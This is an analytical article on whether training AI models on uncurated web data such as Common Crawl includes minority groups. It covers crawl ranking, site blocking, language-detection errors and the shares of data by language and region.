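# Self-supervised learning on uncurated web data and the under-representation of minority groups in Common Crawl

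## Uncurated web training and the claim that it includes everyone

Self-supervised learning trains AI models to predict answers that come from the data themselves. Most large language models and many image models first go through a long stage of this training on broad data, called pretraining, before developers adapt them to particular uses. Because nobody has to label the data by hand, developers can use billions of texts and images from the web. Most open text collections start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a small American nonprofit has collected since 2007.

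Researchers disagree about how uncurated web training affects minority groups. Some argue that uncurated data collected at this scale include everyone, and that the resulting models work for more people than models trained on smaller, hand-picked collections. Others have measured how much of Common Crawl comes from particular groups, and found that the amount is very small and that automatic cleaning removes some of it. A group is under-represented when its share of the data is well below its share of the relevant population, so speakers of Hindi, one of the world's largest languages, can be under-represented as easily as speakers of Māori.

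### Learning from data that nobody has labelled

Language models are usually trained to predict the next word. Given "the baker slid the loaves into the", the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. If the next word on the page is "oven", the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make "oven" more probable in that context. The penalty for each prediction is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual next word. It is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. A thousand-word page provides about a thousand training examples without anyone having to label them, and the procedure is the same in every language, including those that none of the developers can read.

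Images have no next word to predict, so a common way to learn from them without labels is to train a network to match two crops of the same photograph. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022) used this method for SEER, an image model from Meta. The network turns each crop into a list of numbers and compares the list with 16,000 reference patterns, which are also learned during training. This produces a code that records how closely the crop matches each pattern. The network must then predict each crop's code from the other crop. If one crop shows the left half of a market stall and the other shows the right half, the network can only do well by detecting what the halves have in common, such as the fabrics or the look of the street.

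Supervised learning, the older approach, needs people to write a list of categories and assign every picture to one of them. This labelling is expensive, so the collections stay small, and whoever writes the list decides which categories a model learns to recognise.

### Common Crawl, and what "uncurated" means

A web crawler is a program that visits pages and saves copies of them. Gil Elbaz, who had worked at Google, founded Common Crawl to give researchers and small companies the kind of crawl data that only large search engines had. The archive now holds over 300 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*. It grows through separate crawls that each last about two weeks. The newest crawl contains 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts (site names such as en.wikipedia.org), according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).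 About a third of its page addresses were new to the archive. Common Crawl's *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl of nearly the same size, with 2.17 billion pages from 40.4 million hosts.

In interviews for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer both rejected the common description of the archive as a copy of the internet. The engineer called it "very, very small" compared with the number of web addresses that exist. Even so, it supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that powered the first ChatGPT.

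Developers train on filtered versions of the archive because the original is full of menus, error messages, duplicates, pornography and abuse. According to Baack, they usually keep the pages in one language, drop pages that contain certain words, score the rest by how closely they resemble text the developers consider good, and delete duplicates. Google's C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is an often reused filtered version.

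Curation is any deliberate choice, by people or automatic rules, of what enters a training set. Uncurated data are left as a crawler or platform yields them, with no selection by content. By these definitions, the raw Common Crawl archive is uncurated, apart from some manual work against spam, and C4 is curated. Common Crawl's director defends not filtering the content with the example of a researcher who wants to measure how common hate speech is in some country and so needs the hateful pages.

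In practice, data described as uncurated has still been selected. Meta's researchers applied no filter to the billion Instagram images used to train SEER, but they had already chosen to use only public Instagram posts from outside the European Union, which they excluded to comply with EU privacy law. Common Crawl doesn't filter by content, but it ranks sites by harmonic centrality, a score for how closely the rest of the web links to them, and fetches more from sites with high scores. Rogers, in *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021), concludes that the argument over whether to curate is moot because curation is unavoidable and already happening. That conclusion holds against anyone who takes "uncurated" to mean "unselected", but it goes a little far as a reply to people who object to one particular filter.

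### Ways of being in the data

A group can appear in web data as authors, as a language community, or as people whom others write about or photograph, and a page can represent the group in one of these ways without the others. A Māori engineer's English blog about bridges adds a Māori author but no Māori-language text or Māori subjects. A New Zealand government leaflet in Māori adds text in the language, regardless of who translated it. An English news report on a Māori land claim adds Māori people as subjects, but may well have no Māori author.

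Published counts usually capture only one of these. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million training examples from ten datasets, and its geographical tags record the place a text is about, regardless of where it came from. Counts by language, the most common kind, miss every minority that writes in a majority language.

For each of these ways of appearing, one can measure a group's presence (whether it is in the data at all), its share (the fraction of the data it makes up) and its portrayal (how the data depict it). Presence and share correspond to two long-standing senses of "representative", which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) trace through the statistical literature in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*. In the sense of coverage, a representative sample has at least one member from every relevant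 part of the population, which they compare to Noah's Ark. In the other sense, it is a miniature of the population, with every part in its true proportion. A sample with coverage can still get the proportions wrong, and a small miniature can easily leave out a very small group.

Sahu and colleagues conclude that adding languages to a corpus does not by itself make its representation balanced. In the datasets they tagged, each added language increased the number of distinct places the texts were about, but the proportion of text with any cultural content soon stopped rising.

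### The inclusion claim

Supporters of uncurated data rightly argue that choosing and labelling pictures can introduce biases. Meta AI's *SEER* (2021), a post announcing an early version of the model, gives the example of a system trained mostly on household photographs from the United States and Europe, which may fail in a home in Nepal. A year later, Meta AI's *SEER 10B* (2022) says that working without labels made possible a training set "much more geographically diverse than ImageNet", the labelled collection on which researchers had trained most earlier image models. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), by Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes a similar case at a hundred times the scale, calling 100 billion pairs of images and web text "vital for building truly inclusive multimodal systems".

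Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the claim runs:

1. A huge random sample of the web, or of a big platform, contains every group.
2. A self-supervised model learns from whatever the sample contains.
3. So the model serves those groups better.

Saying that a model works "better" for under-represented groups can mean that it serves them better than a model trained on ImageNet does. That is a fairly weak claim, because ImageNet consists mostly of pictures from Western countries. It can also mean that the model serves them about as well as it serves everyone else, which is a far stronger claim and may be false even when the first is true. Meta's own posts mix the two meanings, presenting evidence of improvement over older systems under headings about AI that works for everyone.

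A model also may not learn everything its sample contains. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that random images show some concepts far more often than others, and that a network with too few parameters may learn only the most common ones. To address this, they used a network with 10 billion parameters.

They are more confident about what the sample contains. They checked 10 million of their images, found 192 countries among them, and wrote that random images "naturally represent the geographic and demographic diversity of the world". That sounds like a claim about each group's share of the images, but the count shows only that those countries are present.

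### What a big sample guarantees

Presence is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose that a group accounts for a share $p$ of everything that could be sampled, and that someone draws $N$ items at random. The expected number of items from the group is $Np$, and the chance of getting none at all is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}.$$

If a group accounts for one item in ten thousand ($p = 0.0001$), the expected count in a sample of a billion is 100,000, and chance will rarely move it by more than several hundred either way. The probability of missing the group entirely is less than $10^{-43{,}000}$. A 95% chance of including at least one item from the group takes only about $3/p$ draws, or 30,000.

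If "contains every group" means presence, and the group has any material in the pool, the premise is almost certain. But increasing $N$ does not increase $p$, because multiplying $N$ by ten gives every group ten times as many items.

Wang and colleagues' dataset of 100 billion pairs provides a real example of this, because they sampled their smaller datasets from it at random. Māori makes up 0.001% of the full dataset and English 35.4%. The table lists the shares they reported, along with counts calculated by multiplying those shares by dataset size.

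| Language | Share | Expected pairs in 1 billion | Expected pairs in 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | 0.001% | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Telugu | 0.036% | 360,000 | 36 million |
| Hindi | 0.267% | 2.7 million | 267 million |
| Japanese | 8.752% | 88 million | 8.8 billion |
| English | 35.353% | 354 million | 35 billion |

A million Māori pairs is a lot of material, but at either dataset size there are about 35,000 English pairs for each Māori one. Hindi has several times as many speakers as Japanese but about a thirtieth of the data.

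Moreover, $p$ is the group's share of what can be sampled, which may be far from its share of the world. Photographs posted from Finland had $p = 0$ in the SEER training set, so no value of $N$ would have included them. Survey researchers have measured how badly a large sample can fail to fix this problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey that drew about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. By May 2021 the survey overstated the proportion of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. In April its estimates had been about as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. A rival panel of about 1,000, whose organisers gave tablets and internet access to members who had none, was much more accurate.

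They split the error of such a survey into three factors. For $n$ responses from a population of $M$ people,

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{M-n}{n}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and having the trait, and $\sigma$ is how much the trait varies in the population (close to 0.5 for a yes-or-no trait that splits people about evenly). With about 255 million American adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of about 0.01 is enough to produce an error of 17 points. Truly random sampling keeps $\rho$ far smaller, typically around $1/\sqrt{M}$ whatever the sample size, which here is about 0.00006. When the pool itself is skewed, $\rho$ can be much larger, and extra responses from the same pool don't remove the bias but do make the wrong answer look more precise. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched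 Poll* (2026) describes a case from the 2024 US presidential election in which states with bigger samples had bigger errors in the estimate of Donald Trump's vote.

The Facebook survey also under-represented Black and Asian adults. Black adults made up 12% of the adult population but 6% of the sample, and Asian adults made up 6% of the population but 3% of the sample, even after the organisers had reweighted the responses by age and gender.

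The comparison with surveys is limited because a survey estimates one average for the whole population, which wrong proportions distort. A model might serve a small group well from a tiny share of the data, as long as the absolute number of examples is large enough. This is the best argument for scale, and there is some evidence for it. Wang and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion different pairs and another on 10 billion pairs, each shown ten times. Both models used the same amount of computing and, apart from sampling noise, the same share of data from every group. They then tested how well each model could identify where a household photograph came from, using Dollar Street, a set of pictures from homes of different incomes and countries. Accuracy was 41.7% with the larger set and 35.9% with the smaller. Rare material seems to have become more useful once there was more of it,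 though identifying where a photograph was taken is a much narrower task than serving the people who live there.

Adding data did not have the same effect on portrayal. Given a random image and the labels "Male" and "Female", their models preferred "Male" about 85% of the time, whether they were trained on 1, 10 or 100 billion pairs. More data from the same pool repeats the same patterns of depiction. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) answered the inclusion claim well before these experiments, arguing that size does not guarantee diversity.

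### From a share of people to a share of text

If $p$ is what matters, it helps to know where it comes from. For a group of authors, a page has to pass several steps before it can reach a model, and the losses multiply:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{share of corpus} \propto{}& \text{share of population} \times P(\text{published online}) \times P(\text{fetched}) \\ &\times P(\text{labelled correctly}) \times P(\text{kept by the filters})\end{aligned}$$

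Each probability applies only to material that has passed the earlier steps. Labelling here means language identification, the automatic classification of pages by language. The proportion sign is used because shares must add up to one, so only a group's chances relative to everyone else's matter.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population. Its members are somewhat less likely than other people to be online, and those who are online are somewhat less likely to write in public.

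| Step | Relative chance | Group's share after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Population | – | 10% |
| Being online | 0.7 | 7.2% |
| Writing publicly | 0.5 | 3.7% |
| Fetching by the crawler | 0.5 | 1.9% |
| Correct language label | 0.8 | 1.5% |
| Surviving the filters | 0.6 | 0.9% |

The five chances multiply to 0.084, so the group contributes 0.0084 parts of text against 0.9 from everyone else, or about 0.9% of the total. No single step more than halves the group's relative chance, but together they cut its share about elevenfold. In a crawl the size of the latest one, 0.9% would still be about 20 million pages, so checking only whether the group is present would not reveal the loss.

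Repairing only one step does not achieve much either. With even-handed filters, the group's share would be 1.5%. With even-handed crawling, labelling and filtering, it would be 3.7%. The rest of the gap would come from differences in who is online and who writes there, which changes to the software cannot fix. Developers could still compensate by collecting more text from the group or repeating the text they have.

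Real losses are unlikely to be as independent as the invented ones. The pages a crawler fetches from a minority group may come mostly from its best-connected institutions, whose prose resembles everyone else's, and filters would then remove a smaller share of those pages than of the group's writing overall. Multiplying loss rates from separate studies can therefore give a total that is too high or too low. The formula also applies only to authors. The representation of people as subjects depends first on how much others choose to write about or photograph them, and a group that is constantly in the news can have very little influence over what is published about it even if it appears in a large share of the pages.

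## How Common Crawl chooses which pages to fetch

Fetching is the first step in that formula that Common Crawl has any control over. Common Crawl has a list of roughly ten times as many addresses as it can visit in one crawl, so it has to rank them and choose a cutoff. The ranking depends mostly on links from other sites, which should put groups with few inbound links at a disadvantage. There is good evidence on how the ranking works, but much less on how many pages any particular group loses as a result.

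### From a known address to a fetched page

Common Crawl once relied on lists from other companies. Between 2013 and 2015 the search engine blekko donated its rankings of 140 million websites and 22 billion pages, and the crawler fetched pages from that list. Later donations were too small to keep it going, and since 2017 the process has been almost entirely automatic. The organisation's crawl engineer, Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, gave approximate numbers for most of the steps. Nagel had earlier explained how the software scores pages, in a mailing-list reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. A crawl goes like this:

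1. The software adds new addresses to a database of known ones, called the CrawlDb. About 4 billion come from links in the preceding crawl and another 4 billion from sitemaps, the files in which sites list their own pages. A further 1.5 billion come from a quick side crawl that starts at 40 million homepages and follows links for a day. Addresses that the software has not come across for 13 months drop out. In August 2023 the database held 25 billion, according to Baack.
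2. Each domain (such as wikipedia.org, with all its subdomains) has a harmonic centrality score, and its rank limits how many of its addresses can go forward. In 2022 the limit was 35 million for the top domains and 1,000 for those in the long tail.
3. The software projects the domain's score onto its individual pages, taking account of the links that each page receives.
4. It raises a page's score a little for every day since the last fetch, and by more if it has never fetched the page. It lowers the score for every day since it last came across the address. Pages below a threshold drop out, and the threshold moves to fit a monthly quota.
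5. The fetcher works through the remaining list, waiting at least five seconds between requests to the same host.

According to Nagel, the final list had 4 billion addresses on 45 million domains, and the crawler fetched 3 billion pages from 35 million of them. The other 10 million yielded nothing because of dead pages, network trouble, crawler failures or sites that blocked the crawler.

The quota also reflects a view about quality. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and collect "more junk". That is probably true on average, since many low-ranked pages are spam, but a small community's website may well rank low too. The director called the crawl an "academic sampling of the web", and the crawl engineer thought it "reasonably representative", although neither could say how big the web is.

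### Harmonic centrality

The harmonic centrality of a site $x$ is

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)},$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from site $y$ to site $x$. A site that links to $x$ directly adds 1, a site two links away adds a half, and a site with no route to $x$ adds nothing.

In an invented web of seven sites, six link to the seventh, a national newspaper. The newspaper links to a ministry and a university, the university links to a town library, and the library links to a community site that no other site links to. No site links to the remaining two, a shop and a football blog.

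| Starting site | Links to newspaper | Adds | Links to community site | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Newspaper | – | – | 3 | 0.33 |
| Community site | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Ministry | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Shop | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Football blog | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| **Score** | | **6** | | **2.58** |

The newspaper has six times as many inbound links but little more than twice the score, because indirect routes also add to the score. A link's effect also depends on where it comes from. A link from the football blog would raise the community site's score to 3.33, while one from the newspaper would raise it to 4, because it would also shorten the routes from the ministry, the shop and the blog.

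This difference is very large on a web of realistic size. Suppose there are 100 million sites and a new link from a hub shortens the route from every other site to the community site from four links to three. The community site's score rises by $100{,}000{,}000 \times (1/3 - 1/4)$, or about 8 million. A link from a site with no incoming links adds at most 1. If 500 sites in a small language all linked to one another, each would gain at most 499 from the others, so their rank would depend almost entirely on routes from outside the group.

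Common Crawl uses harmonic centrality because it resists spam. Spammers can make thousands of sites link to each other, but they can't easily get links from hubs. *BUbiNG* (2016), a paper about a different crawler, compared rankings of hosts by several measures. Almost all the top hosts by number of inbound links were spam or service sites, whereas harmonic centrality picked out sites of real interest. Common Crawl still needs other defences. In October 2017, a spam cluster supplied 56 million pages, 1.5% of that month's crawl.

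One of these defences limits how many subdomains the crawler will visit on each domain. In 2022 the limit was 500,000 for the top domains and six for the many low-ranked ones. Under these limits, a small regional blogging service that gives each writer a subdomain could have only six blogs in a crawl, while wordpress.com, which ranked 18th in a 2021 list, could have half a million. The crawler can therefore reach a minority group's writers more easily on a big international platform than on one they run themselves.

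### A core and a changing remainder

Some domains rank so high that they turn up in every crawl. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) estimates how many, using 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025. It models all the domains that the crawler could fetch as an urn. A share $k$ of the urn is a permanent core, and the crawler fetches all of it every time. The crawler fetches a fraction $c$ of the remainder, and new domains replace some of the remainder between crawls.

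A crawl therefore contains $k$ parts core and $(1-k)c$ parts remainder, so the core's share of one crawl is

$$\frac{k}{k + (1-k)c}.$$

If $k = 0.2$ and $c = 0.25$, the core contributes 0.2 to the crawl and the remainder contributes $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$, so a fifth of the domains make up half of the crawl.

Paris and colleagues estimated $k$ and $c$ from the overlap between pairs of crawls and the total number of different domains seen over a run of crawls. The overlap falls as the gap between the crawls grows, but levels off because the core is in both. The core adds nothing to the domain total after the first crawl. The two counts gave conflicting estimates until a core was included, after which both gave a $k$ of about 0.4. The paper gives $c$ as about 0.78. With these values, the formula puts the core at about 46% of a crawl.

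The overlap formula seems to contain a small error. It sets the level at which overlap settles equal to $k$, but by the model's definitions that level should be the core's share of a crawl, which is larger than $k$. With that correction, the estimate of $k$ from the overlap counts would be nearer 0.34, and the core would fill about 40% of a crawl.

Either way, the skew is much milder than in the example with $k = 0.2$. A domain in the remainder has a 78% chance of being in any one crawl, and if it stays online for three crawls, it has about a 99% chance of being in at least one of them. Developers who combine several crawls should miss few of the domains in the urn.

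But these figures count domains, and a core domain may have millions of pages in a crawl where a small one has fifty. The value of $c$ is also an average, and the two kinds of count still give somewhat different values for it. Paris and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the remainder is much harder to catch than the rest. The urn also excludes sites that the crawler has never discovered.

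### Which sites lie outside the core

Paris and colleagues did not look at who runs the domains or what language they use. Baack argues that automated discovery makes content from "digitally marginalized communities" less likely to be included, and suggests that Common Crawl involve more people in choosing what to crawl. The argument follows from how the ranking works, but Baack did not count these communities' pages. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a longer report based on the same interviews, Baack (2024) also rejects the idea that the archive is a representative sample of the web.

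The nearest thing to a measurement comes from inside Common Crawl. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) simulated crawls limited to a tenth of the pages in a sample. The simulated crawler reached 422 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .fr) when it visited hosts at random, but 223 when it visited the most central hosts first. Common Crawl's real procedure favours central hosts less strongly, because the waiting bonus and some random sampling give lower-ranked pages a chance. But a site near the bottom will usually stay there for a while, because the ranks change slowly. Ostendorff found correlations of at least 0.85 between ranks up to 15 months apart.

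Ostendorff also found that a host's centrality varies with its main language. The paper does not report the direction, but non-English hosts are probably less central on the whole. DCLM, a program that scores pages for their usefulness in training, gives non-English hosts much higher scores than English ones. More central hosts score slightly higher among both English hosts (a correlation of +0.064) and non-English hosts (+0.017), but when Ostendorff pooled all the hosts, the correlation became negative (−0.083). Lower centrality among the higher-scoring non-English hosts would explain this reversal.

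That is an inference, and extending it to minority languages requires a second inference, because "non-English" here includes German and Japanese. Sites in very small languages are probably not better connected than sites in German, but testing this directly would require comparing centrality language by language.

But Ostendorff also found that the crawler had already fetched nearly all the known pages of most hosts. The useful pages it had missed were concentrated on a small share of hosts, and among the hosts that Ostendorff could classify, news publishers and scholarly repositories stood out. British sites accounted for 23% of the estimated loss. So once a small site is in the database, the crawler probably fetches most of its known pages, and the bigger obstacle may be getting into the database.

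Many working sites are missing from Common Crawl's domain lists. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) compared lists of domains from Common Crawl with the totals in national registries. The lists covered 13.4% of registered domains in Germany, 23.7% in Slovakia and 31.0% in Poland, where Lawenda had added domains from older crawls and other sources. Some registered domains have no working website, but that explains only part of the gap. In a random sample of 10,000 Slovak domains, 7,787 responded and 2,254 were on the Common Crawl list, so the list held at most 29% of the working sites. Slovak is a national language of the European Union, and coverage may well be worse for languages without state support. Since December 2024, Common Crawl has asked speakers of languages other than English to submit web addresses.

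### What the crawler gets when it arrives

Common Crawl can fetch a site in the core and still miss its minority-language text. It runs its crawler from Virginia and sets American English as the preferred language in each request. Nagel explains that multilingual sites may respond with their English version, either because of that preference or because the request comes from the United States. A bilingual council website could then count as fetched even though only its English pages entered the archive. The archive would include the other version only if it had its own address and the crawler found it.

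The crawler also gets through nearby sites faster. In Nagel's measurements, 100 kilobytes took about 0.6 seconds to arrive from Canadian sites, 1.5 seconds from Vietnamese ones and 1.7 seconds from Iranian ones. Nagel lists these delays among the reasons English may be over-represented.

When Baack interviewed Common Crawl's staff in 2023, about half of the addresses in each monthly crawl had appeared in an earlier one. In the November 2026 crawl, about two-thirds had. This is partly because Common Crawl revisits high-scoring sites such as Wikipedia in every crawl, which leaves less of the quota for pages it has never archived.

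The archive also consists almost entirely of web pages' code and text, with very few images or PDFs. If a community association posts its newsletter as a PDF, the archive may include only the page that links to it. Image datasets such as LAION-400M draw on image links and descriptions from Common Crawl's pages, so they also depend on which pages the crawler fetched.

### Sites that refuse the crawler

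Website owners can block a crawler by naming it in robots.txt, a small file of instructions that Common Crawl says it obeys. Facebook and other large social platforms blocked Common Crawl long before the current dispute over AI training. News publishers began to block AI crawlers in large numbers during 2023. IPTC, a press-technology body, tracks about 500 publishers. According to its *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, 41.3% of them block Common Crawl, more than block any other AI crawler on the list, and half block none of the listed crawlers.

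Blocking is less common elsewhere. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 9.5% of the million most visited sites refused Common Crawl. Known Agents' *What is CCBot?* put the share at 25% among the top thousand in October 2026. Lawenda found that between 0.70% (Germany) and 3.82% (Czechia) of the ordinary national websites on the Common Crawl lists opted out of AI training in any form. These rates are underestimates, because sites that block the crawler tend to be missing from its lists. The Slovak list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

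Some kinds of sites block crawlers more often than others, which changes the mix of sites that remain. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sorted 15,200 sites by the politics of the Americans who shared them on Twitter. OpenAI's crawler was blocked by 18.5% of the sites with balanced audiences, compared with about 7% of those with strongly partisan audiences on either side. They report a similar gap for Common Crawl that did not exist in 2022. In FineWeb, an English dataset made from Common Crawl, the proportion of text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, presumably among only the sites whose audiences they could classify. They don't claim that blocking caused the rise. They found no fall in the educational quality of FineWeb's text.

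Site owners often do not make the decision to block the crawler themselves. *Web Crawl Refusals* (Ansar, Sperotto and Holz, 2025) found that about 800,000 sites that had not blocked Common Crawl in robots.txt still refused it in a crawl from late 2023, usually with an error page. More than half a million of these sites were hosted by one group, Newfold Digital, and a single security rule blocked the crawler from all of them. Lawenda found that platform defaults accounted for 78% of Czech opt-outs, although most of those opt-outs are only requests to developers not to train on the pages, and the crawler can still fetch them.

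When a site blocks Common Crawl's crawler, the block applies only to future crawls. Older crawls stay available unless Common Crawl agrees to remove the site's pages. More than a fifth of the text that FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, had collected before 2024 came from sites that blocked the crawler by 2025. Search Engine Land reported that Digital Content Next, a trade group that represents the New York Times and the Associated Press among others, has demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' pages and remove those it already holds.

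None of these studies counted how many minority groups' sites block the crawler or have a host that does, so the effect on them has to be inferred. Popular sites block the crawler more often, which should raise the share of the crawl that comes from other sites, including small community ones. Blocking by social platforms probably has the opposite effect, since many people who write in public have no website of their own. If a community writes mostly in Facebook groups, the crawler misses both the posts and the links in them, so those links don't raise the centrality of the community's sites elsewhere.

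## Languages and countries in Common Crawl, and text with the wrong language label

Common Crawl doesn't record who wrote a page, but it runs a language detector on nearly every page it fetches. The resulting counts are the closest available measure of how well different groups are represented in the archive. They show huge gaps between languages, many of which have little to do with the number of speakers. The counts for the rarest languages are much less reliable, because detectors miss some text in those languages and mislabel text in other languages as belonging to them.

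### Pages and speakers

After each crawl, Common Crawl publishes the percentage of pages in each language. It identifies languages with CLD2, an older program from Google. According to Common Crawl (2024), CLD2 can distinguish 160 languages and report up to three for a page, but the statistics use only the first. A page with a long English text and a short Welsh one will therefore usually count as English. The statistics give every page equal weight, whatever its length, and exclude PDFs.

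*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the shares of 30 languages in the March 2026 crawl and the number of people who speak each as a first or second language. Each ratio below is a language's share of pages divided by the share of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people who speak it.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of people | Share of pages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
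| Czech | 10 | 0.12% | 1.15% | 9.4 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.0045% | 0.038% | 8.4 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.0091% | 0.049% | 5.4 |
| English | 1,500 | 18% | 41.06% | 2.2 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 13% | 4.99% | 0.37 |
| Arabic | 370 | 4.5% | 0.65% | 0.14 |
| Tamil | 85 | 1.0% | 0.049% | 0.047 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.98% | 0.010% | 0.010 |

Many people speak more than one language, so the shares of people who speak each language add up to well over 100%. The ratios are therefore better for comparing languages with each other than for judging a single language against 1.

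Tamil and Basque have the same share of pages, although Tamil has over a hundred times as many speakers. Icelandic has about 800 times as many pages per speaker as Tagalog. The number of pages in a language seems to depend more on national wealth than on the number of speakers. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) plots each language's number of speakers against its number of web addresses. English has nearly half of the addresses, while languages from low- and middle-income countries have too few, even when hundreds of millions of people speak them.

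Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's tiny share of 0.010 to the dominance of English on the Philippine web. Filipino authors are therefore probably much better represented than Tagalog is.

Text in a minority's language can also come from people outside that minority. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured how much of FineWeb-2, a multilingual dataset made from Common Crawl, came from state media. The share was 17.8% for Uyghur, 8.3% for Turkmen and 6.8% for Khmer, compared with 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese. Russian and Chinese state outlets publish a lot, but there are many more pages from other sources in those languages. In a language with few pages, one or two governments can supply a large part of a model's training text. Some of the difference may come from how the crawler and the dataset's filters selected pages.

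Common Crawl says that its data have "always been biased towards English content", but the size of the bias depends on the comparison. English accounts for 41% of pages, which is more than double its share of speakers but less than its share of websites, which W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts at 49.5% in August 2026. Sites with several language versions complicate both comparisons. *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM*, by the online language observatory OBDILCI, puts these at 15% of websites, with an average of five languages each. Common Crawl may have only the English pages of some of them.

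### African languages

Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), a post from a research lab at the University of Pretoria, puts the share of Common Crawl pages in African languages at 0.057%. In a crawl the size of the latest one, that would be about 1.25 million pages out of 2.2 billion. It is barely more than the share for Basque, a language with fewer than a million speakers. (The figure must leave out Arabic, which has 0.65% on its own.)

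Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and the archive has labels for 28 of them. CLD2 can only assign labels on its list, so a page in one of the other languages gets the wrong label or none. The 0.057% is therefore the share of pages that CLD2 identified as being in an African language, and the true share may be higher.

### Counting by country domain

Common Crawl also groups pages by continent, using country endings in web addresses such as .de or .ke. In its figures for 2026, which run to March, European endings account for 29.7% of pages, Asian 8.9%, South American 3.0%, North American 1.6%, Oceanian 1.5% and African 0.61%. Among pages assigned to a continent, 66% are European and 1.3% are African, although Europe has about 9% of the world's people and Africa about 19%.

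These figures are an unreliable guide to where pages come from, because about 55% of pages have domain endings that belong to no continent, mostly .com. North America's share is only 1.6% because American sites rarely use .us. A shop in Lagos may also use .com, and technology companies everywhere use .io, which belongs to the British Indian Ocean Territory. Africa's true share could be much higher than 0.61%, though it would have to be about thirty times higher to match its share of the world's population.

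Even so, the domain count helps to interpret the language count. Common Crawl has more than ten times as many pages on African domains as pages that CLD2 identified as being in an African language. If all of the latter were on African domains, they would still make up less than a tenth of the pages there. The rest must be mostly in English, French, Arabic or Portuguese, or have the wrong label.

Domain shares also depend heavily on how Common Crawl ran its crawler. European domains fell from 23% of pages in 2012 to 6% in 2013, stayed near 5% for two more years, and were back at 21% by 2017. In the low years, the crawler worked from lists donated by blekko. In 2023 the shares of British, Brazilian and Australian domains all fell by about half or more from the year before, then recovered in 2024. Publishers in all three countries are unlikely to have published less at the same time, so the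 crawler was probably the cause. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, use Common Crawl's page counts as a proxy for each language's presence on the web. With this proxy, changes in the crawler can look like changes in the web.

### How a detector picks a language

Most detectors work from short sequences of letters. A developer collects sample texts in each language and counts how often each sequence occurs. "Wh" is common in English, for example, and "ij" in Dutch. CLD2 belongs to a family of programs known as naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence by multiplication. For a text with letter sequences $g_1, \dots, g_n$, the probability of language $L$ is

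$$P(L \mid g_1,\dots,g_n) \propto P(L) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(g_i \mid L),$$

where $P(g_i \mid L)$ is how often the sequence occurs in that language and $P(L)$ is how common the language is to begin with. The detector chooses the language with the highest result. Newer tools learn their weights in a different way but still need labelled samples.

If a typical sequence in a text is three times as likely in the right language as in an unrelated one, twenty sequences favour the right language by $3^{20}$, or more than three billion to one. If the other language is a close relative and each sequence is only 1.1 times as likely in the right language, twenty sequences favour the right language by about 7 to 1. A hundred sequences would raise that to about 14,000 to 1, but web pages contain many short lines, such as menus, captions and comments. These figures also overstate the evidence, because neighbouring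 sequences overlap and are not independent.

A rare language may also be missing from CLD2's list, and being listed doesn't guarantee that CLD2 can identify it. In the 2023 mailing-list thread *Doubt about supported languages in CC*, Common Crawl's engineer pointed out that comments in CLD2's test files show that its makers did not train it for every language it lists.

Even when a language identification tool has been trained on a language, its training text may look nothing like the web. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, point out that for most low-resource languages the main source of training text is religious, often a translation of the Bible. A tool whose only Chichewa training text is scripture may not recognise a Chichewa forum post about football. GlotLID, which covers more than 1,800 languages, tends to favour religious text when it selects web pages,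 so a dataset built with it may contain too much scripture and too little ordinary conversation. Even in English, language identification tools do worse on non-standard varieties.

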